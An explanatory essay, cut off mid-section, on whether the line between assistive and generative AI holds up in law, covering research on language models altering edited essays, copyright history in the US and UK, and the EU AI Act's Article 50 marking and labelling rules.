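# Does the line between assistive and generative AI hold up as a basis for regulation?

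## What the distinction is and where it came from

Rules about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on a distinction between assistive AI, which helps a person make something, and generative AI, which makes the thing itself. An author who used AI to correct her punctuation usually does not have to tell readers and keeps her copyright. An author who publishes a chapter that an AI system wrote may have to label it and may hold no copyright in the text. If the chapter libels somebody, a court may have to decide whose words they were.

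Most uses of AI in writing fall between correcting commas and producing a whole chapter. A person with a rough paragraph can ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to correct it, rewrite it or expand it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of all three on essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student argued that a slow transition to the cars would cause "lingering tension" and that, since the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps" America was not ready. The researchers asked Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to fix surface errors without changing the content. The student's two sentences had no grammatical mistakes, but the model removed the "perhaps" and wrote that the tension would last until production costs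 fell. It also reversed the student's point by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

The edits made in response to the other requests went further. Given a general instruction to improve a different paragraph, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini condensed four objections to self-driving cars into half a sentence and ended with a call for "continued investment and deployment". Google's gemini-2.5-flash, asked to expand the text, cut a student's reference to *Back to the Future* and added a remark about the cars' "complex dual potential".

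These are examples that the researchers picked out, and the test was harsher than ordinary proofreading, because the models also received an expert's written comments on each draft. Some of the new substance may be a response to those comments. But the students had revised their own drafts with the same comments in hand, and they changed much less. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the drafts using sentence embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved a short way, in various directions. The models' revisions moved a long way in a common direction, even when the instruction was to make only the necessary corrections. (Embeddings pick up some style along with meaning, so not all of that distance need be a change of argument.)

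In assistive use, AI corrects, refines or carries out something a person has already made or decided. In generative use, the system determines content that the person did not supply. A work has mixed authorship when a person determined some of its content and an AI system determined the rest. For example, if a student asks a model to check a paragraph's grammar and the model also adds a claim about production costs, the grammar check is assistive but the added claim is generative. If the student handed in that paragraph, they would be handing in a work of mixed authorship, quite possibly without noticing.

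The definitions do not settle every case. If a person asks for a paragraph explaining why Google is testing self-driving cars, whether the model carried out the person's decision or determined content the person never supplied depends on how finely one describes the decision. Abdulhai and colleagues faced a similar problem in a second experiment, in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness and 55 of them could use a language model. The researchers classed people as influenced by the model, rather than as heavy users, if they reported generating less than 40% of their text with it and their chat logs confirmed this. Of the 55, 28 fell into the lighter group. Heavy use was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. The threshold was workable for an experiment, but it measures how much text came from the model, and a single inserted sentence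 can reverse an argument.

### One process for editing and drafting

An old-fashioned spellchecker compares each word with a list and flags the ones that do not match. It leaves the rest as the writer typed them.

A language model, by contrast, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. When a user pastes in a paragraph and asks for corrections, the model continues the text formed by the paragraph and the request, generating the entire "corrected" paragraph anew. Most of the original words reappear because training has made copying them the most likely continuation, but nothing in the procedure prevents them from changing. If the user types only a request for a paragraph about self-driving cars, the same computation runs on a shorter input.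 Some editing software has the model generate only the changes and pastes them into the original. This protects the rest of the text, but the changes are still generated by the same process.

Even light edits by a language model can drift from the writer's style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tracked 13 features of style in 2,700 rewrites of 300 personal narratives, produced by three models under three different prompts. When the prompt was simply to improve the text, every feature shifted by a statistically significant amount for every model, and 59% of the shifts were large by the usual statistical convention. All three models shifted all 13 features in the same direction, towards more varied vocabulary, fewer contractions, less use of the first person and more elaborate punctuation. The grammar-only results from Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a narrower prompt does not solve the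 problem.

Image models raise the same difficulty. Many of them work by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits the prompt. The same process can take a stranger out of a holiday photograph. The user marks the area, and the model generates new background to match the surrounding pixels, a technique known as inpainting. The user could instead add a dragon by marking the same area and typing a different prompt.

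The name of a program doesn't settle whether its tools are assistive or generative, because one program, and sometimes one menu, can hold both. In its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), the U.S. Copyright Office said that an artist who edits an image in Adobe Photoshop remains its author, much as a musician may use a guitar pedal. A footnote excluded Photoshop's AI-powered features from that statement and left them for separate analysis.

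The line therefore has to depend on how a system is used, not on the technology. The Copyright Office reached this conclusion in 2025, writing that the distinction depends on "how the system is being used, not on its inherent characteristics" (quoted in *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?*, a 2025 post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World). That is a sound answer, but it is harder to apply than sorting products into two lists. A regulator needs to know what the person supplied and what the system returned, and the finished text rarely shows either.

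### From the 1965 question to the 1988 Act

The distinction entered the law through copyright. In the annual report for 1965, the US Register of Copyrights, Abraham Kaminstein, considered works made with computers. The "crucial question", he wrote, was whether such a work was "basically one of human authorship", with the computer only "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had "conceived and executed" the traditional elements of authorship. These elements were literary, artistic or musical expression and the selection and arrangement of material. His question concerned who did what rather than the kind of machine. He also assumed that a work would fall on one side or the other, using the word "basically" to cover works that were hard to classify.

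In 1974 Congress asked a commission to study, among other things, works that computers help to create. The 1978 *Final Report* of the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works, usually known as CONTU, in effect concluded that the second half of Kaminstein's question described nothing real. CONTU saw no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship. A computer was "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, and the author was whoever used it. Artificial intelligence that could create works independently had not arrived, and CONTU treated it as too speculative to consider, citing a letter from John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's AI laboratory. CONTU concluded that existing law was enough, but that Congress and the Copyright Office should keep watch.

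CONTU's argument rests on one premise, that a computer does "only what it is directed to do in the way it is directed". This was a fair description of most software in the 1970s. It fit less well with one of the commission's own examples, a program that selects a series of notes and arranges them into a composition, because selection and arrangement were on Kaminstein's list. At the time, the Copyright Office asked applicants for details about computer music and registered a piece only if they had exercised sufficient control over its production.

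The premise that a tool only carries out its user's decisions fails for a language model. The researchers asked for a grammar check and received a theory about production costs. By 2023 the Copyright Office was comparing a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. It was also again beginning its examinations with the question Kaminstein had asked nearly sixty years earlier. Its current test, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), is whether a person had enough control over the work's expressive elements, such as its wording or composition.

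Britain took the possibility of a machine author more seriously than CONTU had. Lord Young of Graffham, the trade secretary, introduced the House of Lords' *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill* (1987) by telling peers that it might already be feasible for a computer to produce works with no ascribable human author. He believed the bill was the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. It became the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 178, quoted in the law firm Taylor Wessing's *EU v UK tests*, defines a computer-generated work as one that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". Under section 9(3), the author is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts 50 years from when the work is made.

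Parliament therefore limited the computer-generated category to works with no human authorship at all. The consequences of being in it are also milder than in the United States, because a computer-generated work still gets copyright, though for a shorter term.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concedes that section 9(3) has a flaw. The section covers only original works, and courts have since defined an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, bearing a personal touch. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that definition. The government doubts that a court would hold that the section has no effect, because Parliament plainly meant it to have one, but no case law establishes what that effect is.

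In that report, published in March 2026, the government proposed to remove the protection. It had found minimal evidence that anyone relied on it, and 78% of the online respondents who answered the questions on the subject did not want to keep it. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, noted in a letter of 13 October 2026 (*AI and copyright*, 2026) that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take, so section 9(3) appears still to be law. If it is removed, the line will matter more in Britain than it does now. Copyright would continue to cover works that people make with AI assistance, such as the government's examples of a photograph that its photographer edits with an AI tool and a literary work that its writer edits with an AI assistant. Text and images on the other side of the line would lose copyright altogether.

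### What lawmakers use the line for

Copyright lawyers used the distinction to decide who, if anyone, held rights in a work. It is still used to assign rights and credit, now including who is named as the inventor on a patent or the author of a research paper. Lawmakers have since added two more uses. The first is to protect audiences from deception, as in the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content but exempts tools that assist with standard editing. The second is to assign responsibility for harm, for which lawmakers use the same distinction or something close to it. When an AI system produces a defamatory sentence or dangerous instructions, somebody has to decide whether the user or the company behind the system is responsible, and a company whose system only tidied the user's own words has a stronger case that it is not.

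Deception depends on what an audience will wrongly believe, copyright on who made the creative choices, and responsibility on who added the harmful part. Erasing one face from a photograph of a meeting takes almost no creativity and alters few pixels, yet it can mislead everyone who sees the picture. A model that composes a sonnet for a birthday card makes all the creative choices without misleading anyone in a way that matters. Because deception and copyright depend on different facts, there is no obvious reason why a single line, wherever one draws it, should classify both cases correctly.

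The distinction still appeals to lawmakers. It exempts spellcheckers, guitar pedals and photographers' contrast sliders, and it is easy to understand. In the Copyright Office's version, AI may "assist rather than stand in for human creativity". The distinction also keeps the rules manageable. Abdulhai and colleagues put the number of people who use language models each week at more than a billion, many of them for help with writing, and a duty that covered every such use would put a notice on a large share of the world's office email. Respondents to the British consultation broadly agreed that content made with AI should carry a label, but many wanted firm rules only for wholly AI-generated content and a more nuanced approach to AI-assisted work. Finally, the distinction lets legislators leave existing law unchanged. CONTU saw no need for a new statute in 1978, nor did the Copyright Office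 in 2025.

A spellchecker is easy to classify as assistive because it compares words with a list and cannot add a claim. But many people now check their spelling by pasting the text into a language model, which can add claims.

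## The EU's duty to mark and label AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark what their AI systems generate, but exempts a system to the extent that it performs "an assistive function for standard editing". A company that breaches the article faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a language model adds a claim to a paragraph that somebody asked it to proofread, its maker's legal position depends on whether that addition counts as assistive.

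Article 50 is meant to protect audiences. The *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains the final guidelines on the article from the European Commission (the EU's executive), gives its aim as reducing the risks of impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud. The exemption for editing, however, depends on what the system did to a text or picture, and a slight edit can still deceive. Much of the difficulty with Article 50 comes from this mismatch between its aim and the exemption.

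### Providers mark, deployers label

The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop AI systems, or have others develop them, and put them on the market under their own names, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Deployers use AI systems under their own authority for professional purposes. A newspaper whose reporters draft with a chatbot is a deployer.

Article 50(2) requires providers to make their systems' audio, images, video and text "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Providers can hide a watermark in the content, attach a metadata tag to the file, or combine several techniques. This marking is for software, and most readers and viewers will never notice it. The provider also has to make a means of detection available, so that anyone suspicious of a picture can check it and get an answer in plain language.

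Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, providers do not have to mark output if their system only assists with standard editing, or if it does not "substantially alter the input data" supplied by the deployer or the meaning of that data. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt. Locize, a translation-software company, quotes the article at length in its guide *Is machine-translated content "AI-generated" under the EU AI Act?* (2026).

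The words "to the extent" mean that the exemption applies to individual functions, not whole products, so a chatbot that writes speeches and also corrects commas needs to mark only the speeches. This fits the US Copyright Office's conclusion that how the technology is used matters, not the technology itself. But it leaves the provider with the awkward job of classifying each answer before it leaves the system, probably with software. A provider could avoid this by marking everything, since the exemption doesn't forbid marking exempt content. But then a letter that a person wrote and only had checked for spelling would carry the same mark as one that a model composed.

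The European Commission treats content that combines human and AI-made material as synthetic, so one generated paragraph in an otherwise human essay is apparently enough to bring the essay under the duty. Some output falls outside the duty, including single words, image captions, source code and messages that machines send only to each other.

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label deep fakes and text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label must be a notice that people can see or hear, so deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, which nobody can perceive without a tool.

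Private individuals are not deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, gives the example of an exempt private user who makes deep fakes and spreads them on social media. The Commission was stricter a few months earlier. Its *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published for comment in May 2026, would have required a resident to label a deep fake of the town's mayor if they shared it publicly to criticise local policy.

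Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking, while deployers got no extension. Content from before August doesn't have to be marked or labelled, with one exception. If an AI system wrote a text on a matter of public interest in July and a website published it in September, the website had to label it or have it properly reviewed. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, and for EU institutions it is €750,000. National market surveillance authorities, which oversee EU product rules, do most of the enforcement.

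Those authorities will mostly take their reading of Article 50 from the Commission's guidelines, which the law firm Faegre Drinker describes as their primary reference. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the text only on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only when the Commission formally adopted them, once it had every language version. By 5 November, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 language versions.

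### The code of practice drops the distinction

The first attempt to sort AI content into kinds came before the guidelines, in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with Article 50(2) and (4). The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the code and set up two working groups, one on marking by providers and one on labelling by deployers.

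The first draft, of 17 December 2025, sorted content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", with different disclosure requirements for each. "AI-assisted" content still called for disclosure, so the category was closer to mixed authorship than to spellchecking.

The second draft, of 5 March 2026, dropped both categories. AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a newsletter article from that month, reports that the Commission presented the change as a simplification, with more flexibility and less burden for companies. AI Central suspected that the Commission had tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the regime. Its examples show why that would have been hard. A photographer who removes a power line from a landscape and a propagandist who fabricates a picture of a politician both use generative systems. So do a journalist who asks a model to restructure a paragraph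 and an agency that has a model write an entire press release.

A more charitable explanation for removing the categories is that if both kinds of content need a disclosure anyway, making deployers choose between them adds work and the risk of error, with little benefit to the audience. But removing the categories left deployers without criteria for deciding when a disclosure was due, as AI Central complained. The final code, dated 10 June 2026, kept separate icons, but their use is optional. According to Locize, 83 providers (including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic) and 152 deployers had signed the code by 31 July.

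### One definition, two sets of answers

The guidelines therefore had to define where assistance ends. The Commission defined standard editing in the May draft and kept the definition unchanged in July. Standard editing is "preparing existing content for publication or distribution", for example through small edits to readability, grammar, quality and format, and it "does not involve generating new content". Editing is no longer standard when it materially changes the content in ways that affect its "meaning, style or intent". Much the same factors determine whether an alteration is substantial and so falls outside the other exemption. The Commission wants such alterations assessed case by case.

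The Commission must mean new substance by "new content," because it lists grammar correction as exempt. Read literally, the phrase would deny the exemption to every edit by a language model, since the model generates even the words it leaves unchanged.

The reference to style is harder to dismiss, because many everyday requests to "tidy this up" would fail the Commission's definition, judging by the shifts in style that *Voice Under Revision* measured. The Commission's July text also exempts "minor stylistic polishing", but only if it does not change the text's style. It is unclear what polishing would meet that condition.

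The wording of a request does not guarantee that the result is exempt either. Claude Haiku was asked for standard editing but reversed the student's point about self-driving cars, so under the Commission's definition the provider should mark the output. To do that, the provider would have to detect the change in meaning automatically.

The Commission supplements the definition with lists of examples. These did change between May and July.

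| What the AI system does | Draft, May 2026 | Final, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar and spelling | Exempt | Exempt |
| Makes minor stylistic improvements | Not listed | Exempt if style and meaning stay the same |
| Translates a text | Mark | Exempt |
| Summarises a text | Mark | Mark |
| Paraphrases or rewrites a text | Not listed | Mark if it goes beyond minor correction |
| Turns black-and-white images into colour | Mark | Exempt |
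| Blurs or pixelates faces | Mark | Exempt |
| Deletes or obscures backgrounds | Mark | Exempt |
| Adds or removes objects | Mark | Mark if this changes the meaning and substance |
| Makes extreme changes to light or colour | Mark | Mark if this changes the meaning |
| Alters a person's body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |

In the draft, whether an edit needed a mark depended mostly on the kind of operation. Turning a grey sky blue required one whether the picture was evidence of the weather or an advertisement. In the final version, the Commission added a condition about meaning to several of the operations that still need marking, which brings the lists closer to the definition and to the article's purpose.

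Some of the entries that moved to the exempt side are easier to defend than others. Blurring a face only removes information, and it leaves an obvious trace. But to colour a photograph from the 1930s, a model has to choose a colour for somebody's coat, which neither the photograph nor the user specifies. This is a fairly pure case of generative use, and a viewer could easily believe the coat really was that colour.

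Deleting a background can do more harm than either. Removing the protest behind a minister in a photograph changes what the picture means. The Commission attached no condition to background deletion in its list, so a provider could cite the list to argue that no mark is required. An authority could answer that the edit changes the picture's meaning and is therefore not standard editing. The authority probably has the better argument, since the examples illustrate the definition. But the Commission could have avoided the dispute by adding the same condition it attached to removing objects and persons.

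### Why translation moved

The Commission gave no reasons for the reversals in its chapter on marking. It says in the introduction that stakeholders' comments on the draft informed the final guidelines. It accepted comments until 3 June, and the published responses are the best guide to why it made the reversals.

Conventus Law pointed out that the draft covered even single-purpose tools such as translation engines, whose makers had so far assumed that the debate about marking concerned other companies. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, objected in its *Consultation Response* (2026) that requiring translations to be marked "seems to contradict" the Commission's own definitions. It asked whether the mark would belong on the translation or on the final document, and what would happen to documents whose format the law prescribes, such as the key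 information sheets given to investors.

In its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026), DIHK, which represents the German chambers of commerce, asked for a minimum threshold below which no duty would apply, and for explicit exemptions for "simple translation aids" and technical corrections to images. Its main worry was that "if everything requires marking, no one will pay attention to the markers."

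Locize explains well the legal question of whether AI translations must be marked, although it sells translation software and had an interest in the answer. The case for marking is that the model produces every word of a translation. It chooses the vocabulary, register and sentence structure, a mistake in any of these can change the meaning, and the result is a new text in another language. The argument against marking is that a faithful translation by definition preserves the meaning, and the Act exempts systems that do not substantially alter the meaning of their input.

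The disagreement is about what a translation alters. A good translation preserves the meaning but replaces all of the words. Under the Commission's guidelines, an alteration is substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input data *or* its meaning, so a translation would seem not to qualify for the exemption. It could still qualify if the input is taken to be the text's content rather than its words. That is a sensible way to think about translation, but if the input is just its meaning, it is not clear why the Act mentions the two separately.

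Locize attributes the reversal to pushback in the consultation. The timing supports this, since banks and chambers of commerce asked for the exemption in early June and the Commission granted it in July. The banks had also argued that a summary drawn only from the input should count as an insubstantial change, and that human review should excuse providers from marking as it excuses publishers from labelling. The Commission accepted neither proposal, and it did not adopt the German threshold.

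Retailers got a similar result. EuroCommerce, which represents European retailers and wholesalers, complained in its letter of 18 June, *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), that the exemptions for standard editing and for insubstantial changes "remain insufficiently clear". It asked for clear thresholds and practical examples. The Commission added examples but left both definitions unchanged. All of these groups represent businesses that would have to pay for marks or labels, so their agreement is useful evidence of the burden but weak evidence of what audiences need to know.

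### Deep fakes and the audience's beliefs

The duty to label deep fakes rests on a different test. The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, sound recording or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to ...". Because the definition covers manipulated as well as generated content, the amount of AI involvement matters less than whether the content would mislead people.

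The Commission reads "existing" in the Act's definition of a deep fake broadly, to cover any subject that could plausibly exist. An invented politician on an invented street therefore qualifies, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. AFME objected that this goes beyond the Act's wording. The objection has some force, although a fabricated witness to a real event can mislead people as much as a fake of somebody famous. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant. If the foreseeable audience includes children or people who know little about AI, content may qualify if it would fool some of them.

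Broadcasters and retailers feared that this would put labels on almost everything. The European Broadcasting Union's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), a press release about a joint letter with private broadcasters, warned that audiences would stop noticing labels and so miss them where they mattered most. EuroCommerce gave the example of a shop that generates a picture of a living room to show a sofa.

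The Commission partly accommodated them. It kept its reading of "existing", but it now allows deployers to consider where the content will appear and whether the audience there expects it to be authentic. Generated scenery in a feature film is unlikely to need a label. An advertisement showing a real car in front of a generated landscape does not need one, as long as it is not likely to mislead people about the car. An image that makes the product itself look better than it does in real life is a deep fake. Deep fakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure that does not spoil the work.

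Small edits usually do not turn a genuine picture into a deep fake. The European Commission gives colour correction, cosmetic adjustments and the removal of a passer-by as examples, but says that substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic image may change how people judge its authenticity. A newspaper could therefore have to label an image with a deleted background, even though deleting backgrounds is on the list of edits that the software company need not mark.

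EuroCommerce had warned about this overlap, arguing that treating the same edits as deep fakes would defeat the purpose of the exemptions. Yet the two results make sense, because the company that makes the editing tool cannot know whether a picture will end up in a furniture catalogue or on a front page. The newspaper does know, so it is better placed to judge what its readers will believe. The practical weakness is that whoever receives the picture next may find no mark in the file and have only the newspaper's word for what happened to it.

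### Text that an editor answers for

The duty to label is narrower for text. It applies to published text meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest, a category that covers politics, public health, consumer safety and economic, scientific or cultural developments that merit public debate. A newspaper has to label an AI-generated summary of its reporter's article about a town council decision, and a meteorological institute has to label an AI-generated storm warning, unless the exception described below applies. The duty does not cover fantasy novels, or advertising copy that makes no claims about subjects such as health or sustainability.

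The publisher does not have to label the text if two conditions are met. A person must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. According to the European Commission, human review means that somebody with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses it in practice. Correcting the spelling, having a policy on paper or getting another AI system to review the text does not count. The publisher should also make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find.

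The duty to label text of public interest depends on whether somebody has checked the text and takes responsibility for it, not on how much of it the AI system wrote. A listed company can have a model write its entire sustainability report, ask its compliance staff to review it, and publish it without a label. A lifestyle website that lets a model alter part of an article on diet and disease, and publishes it without review, must label it. For this kind of text, then, the Act does not really use the line between assistive and generative AI.

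This is a reasonable choice if the danger is that readers will rely on claims that nobody has verified. It doesn't help a reader who only wants to know whether a person wrote the article. The German chambers had a different complaint, that publishers would have to prove proper review separately for every item. DIHK suggested assessing the organisation instead, and accepting a documented workflow, named responsibilities and qualified reviewers as sufficient. The Commission did not go that far, but it lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes and other publishers point to professional standards or the code of practice.

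The Commission's final guidelines also add a rule that was not in the draft. The publisher loses the exception if anyone uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate a text after the editor has signed it off. For example, if an editor approves a 900-word article on a vaccine and a colleague then uses AI to cut it to 600 words, the shorter version is AI-manipulated text that nobody has reviewed, and it presumably needs a second review or a label.

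The Commission is less clear about how small a change can cancel the exception. It first refers to any AI modification and then, in the next sentence, to "substantive" intervention. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in its *EU AI Act Update*, interprets the rule as covering material changes, which is probably right. On that reading, a final spelling check does not cancel the exception if it changes only the spelling. A publisher who uses a language model for this has reason to compare the two versions for other changes.

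### Does a translation need a label?

Another new example in the Commission's list of text that qualifies for the review exception is an AI-supported translation of a human-written article that a person has then reviewed. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the guidelines. If translation counts as standard editing, the translated article is still the human author's work, and it is hard to see why its publisher would need an exception from a duty to label AI-generated or manipulated text.

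One explanation is that the exemption for standard editing appears in Article 50(2), which binds providers, but not in Article 50(4), which binds deployers. A translation could therefore count as manipulated text when a newspaper publishes it, even though the translation system's provider did not have to mark it. This reading follows the structure of the Act, but it is too broad, because spellchecking would also count as manipulation under Article 50(4). A small website that ran its own article on local health services through a spellchecker would have to label the article unless someone with relevant knowledge reviewed it.

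The Commission evidently does not want that result, since it says that only a substantive AI intervention after sign-off cancels the exception. But if trivial changes do not count as manipulation under Article 50(4), translation must be more than trivial under that provision. Yet the Commission's chapter on marking lists translation with grammar correction and the removal of dust spots.

The Commission may have included the example only to reassure publishers that a reviewed translation is safe, without deciding whether an unreviewed one is. Locize recommends human review wherever it matters. This is prudent advice, but Locize also has an interest in giving it, because its software helps customers do that review.

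A better explanation is that the two duties have different purposes. Marking lets people distinguish what a machine made from what a person made, and a reader of a faithful translation is not mistaken about whose argument it is. Labelling public-interest text matters most when nobody has checked the text, and translations can contain errors. A health notice that loses the word "not" when translated into Portuguese is dangerous whoever wrote the original. A translation can therefore be an edit for the purpose of marking and an unverified text for the purpose of labelling. However, the Commission did not give this explanation, and an authority could use the guidelines to defend treating an unreviewed machine translation of an official notice either way.

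### Proportion and the undefined term

The Commission defends its overall approach as proportionate. In May it said the guidelines should help people comply in a "consistent, effective and uniform manner", and in July it added "proportionate" to the list. It reasons that in some settings the cost of marking is out of proportion to the small gain in people's ability to recognise AI content.

The concessions that follow from this are sensible. A car's navigation system needs only simple metadata, as long as its output cannot leave the vehicle. Technical documents need no mark at all if they stay within the organisations concerned and only a limited group of professionals will read them. Scenes that a video game generates in real time may go unmarked if marking is not feasible, nobody records them and the players know they are AI-made. DIHK found the industrial exemption in the May draft too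 narrow to be useful, because sending a document to one customer or supplier would end it. The July version keeps that restriction. A company can at least tell whether it meets these conditions, since they concern where the output goes and who sees it.

It is less certain when the exemption for standard editing applies. In March, AI Central rightly complained that companies had no criteria for deciding what counts as AI-generated. The guidelines have since provided a definition and several dozen examples, but EuroCommerce's later objection that the terms are difficult to apply in practice still stands. Two careful people could disagree about whether a rewritten paragraph has changed in style, and the Commission says it depends on the case.

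Legislation often uses broad terms, and courts clarify their meaning over time. The Commission describes the guidelines as a first interpretation and has promised to review them in light of practice and the Court's judgments, after which it may amend or withdraw them. This gradual approach may work well for deep fakes and public-interest text, where an editor or advertiser looks at one item and thinks about its audience.

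The tools for marking AI content are not yet in good shape. AI Central cited an audit of 50 generative AI systems in which only eight had implemented invisible watermarking, and noted that most social media platforms strip metadata from uploaded files. It is also unclear whether anyone can detect AI's part in a text that a person has since edited. Even a provider with excellent watermarks would need to know which outputs to put them on. It can't spend months on each output, as a court can on one altered photograph, because it has to build the decision into its software before the first user asks for a quick check of a paragraph.

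## Copyright in works made partly with AI

Unlike a software provider, the officials who apply the line in American copyright law can write to a person and ask how they made a work. Examiners handle about half a million applications for registration a year, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over an AI-generated picture. Copyright arises when a person creates a work, even if no one registers it. But American authors generally have to apply for registration before they can sue, and a certificate gives them a legal presumption that their copyright is valid.

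The U.S. Copyright Office asks whether a human author "determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). "Sufficient" sets a low bar. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that even a slight amount of creativity is enough but hard work alone is not. "Expressive" excludes ideas, so anyone may paint a cat in a dressing gown, and copyright covers only a painter's particular version. Most disputes about AI are over whether the user "determined" the expression, because a user may have the idea for a picture while the system determines what it looks like.

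The Copyright Office took its understanding of "author" from cases older than AI. In 1884 a company that had copied a photograph argued that photographs have no author, because a machine makes them. The Supreme Court disagreed because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light, and those decisions gave the picture its form.

Later courts considered whether people who instruct others are the authors of what those others make. A man who told a printer in detail how to combine a set of maps was the author of the result, since the printer only had to carry out his directions. A woman who told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform was not an author of the program. An organisation did not become the author of a sculpture by commissioning it and sending the sculptor detailed suggestions. An author can therefore leave the execution to somebody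 else only if it is "rote or mechanical".

### Assistance that leaves copyright alone

Film studios, musicians and programmers told the U.S. Copyright Office that they had used software for years to make actors look older or younger, identify chord progressions, find errors in code and remove crowds from a scene. Some of this software now runs on AI, and they did not want to lose copyright for using it. The Office answered that assistive uses that enhance human expression do not limit protection, while uses in which the system makes expressive choices need further analysis. A writer who asks a chatbot for ideas or an outline and then writes the book herself also keeps her copyright, because she consults the output without incorporating it.

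The US Copyright Office refused to base copyright protection on the type of AI system used. The company Scenario had proposed presuming copyright in the output of systems that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images together, and presuming none in the output of simpler systems. That rule would have been easy to administer, but a person can use either kind of system by typing one short prompt.

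Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* makes the good objection that the Office did not explain why a tool that ages an actor gives its user more control than other AI tools that follow directions, or why that tool's choices are any less "expressive". When a director uses a model to make a 70-year-old actor look 30, the model has to generate new skin, hair and a jawline, so its output determines much of how the character looks.

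The objection has limited consequences for film studios because the Copyright Office can treat the parts of a work of mixed authorship separately. A film with AI-generated special effects is copyrightable as a film, even if nobody holds copyright in the effects. If de-ageing counts as generative, the studio at worst loses its copyright claim to what the model added. The EU's marking duty does not allow a work to be divided this way.

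### The cat in the robe

To show why a prompt is not enough for copyright, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote one and ran it in Google's Gemini. The Office asked for a professional photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added more than a dozen terms about fog, lighting, focus and composition. Gemini's image included the cat, glasses and pipe but not the highly detailed wood the Office had requested. Gemini also filled in details the prompt didn't specify, including the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, what it wore under the robe, and a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

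The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make their writer the author of the output. A prompt conveys ideas, and the system largely determines how to express them. Some systems also rewrite the user's prompt before acting on it, as ChatGPT did for OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3, which adds a step between the user's words and the picture.

Most commenters agreed with one another that a short prompt doesn't make the user an author of the output. Universal Music Group compared the prompter to somebody who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song in a major key and then claims to have co-written it. Commenters to the Office were divided over more detailed prompts. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, all law professors, argued that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original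 conception should count as its author. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, accepted that a prompter could qualify this way but expected it to be rare.

Users also revise prompts, sometimes hundreds of times, until they like the result. An association of Christian publishers compared such a user to an artist who keeps adding paint to the canvas until the picture matches her vision. The Authors Guild instead compared the process to spinning a roulette wheel. The Office agreed with the Guild and likened revising a prompt to rolling the dice again.

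The Office's comparison is fair for a system that offers only prompts. A painter keeps adding to the same picture, whereas each new prompt starts a new one, so a user who liked the cat and disliked the hand could not keep one and remove the other. But image generators have since acquired better tools, which the comparison does not describe.

### Drawings and photographs as prompts

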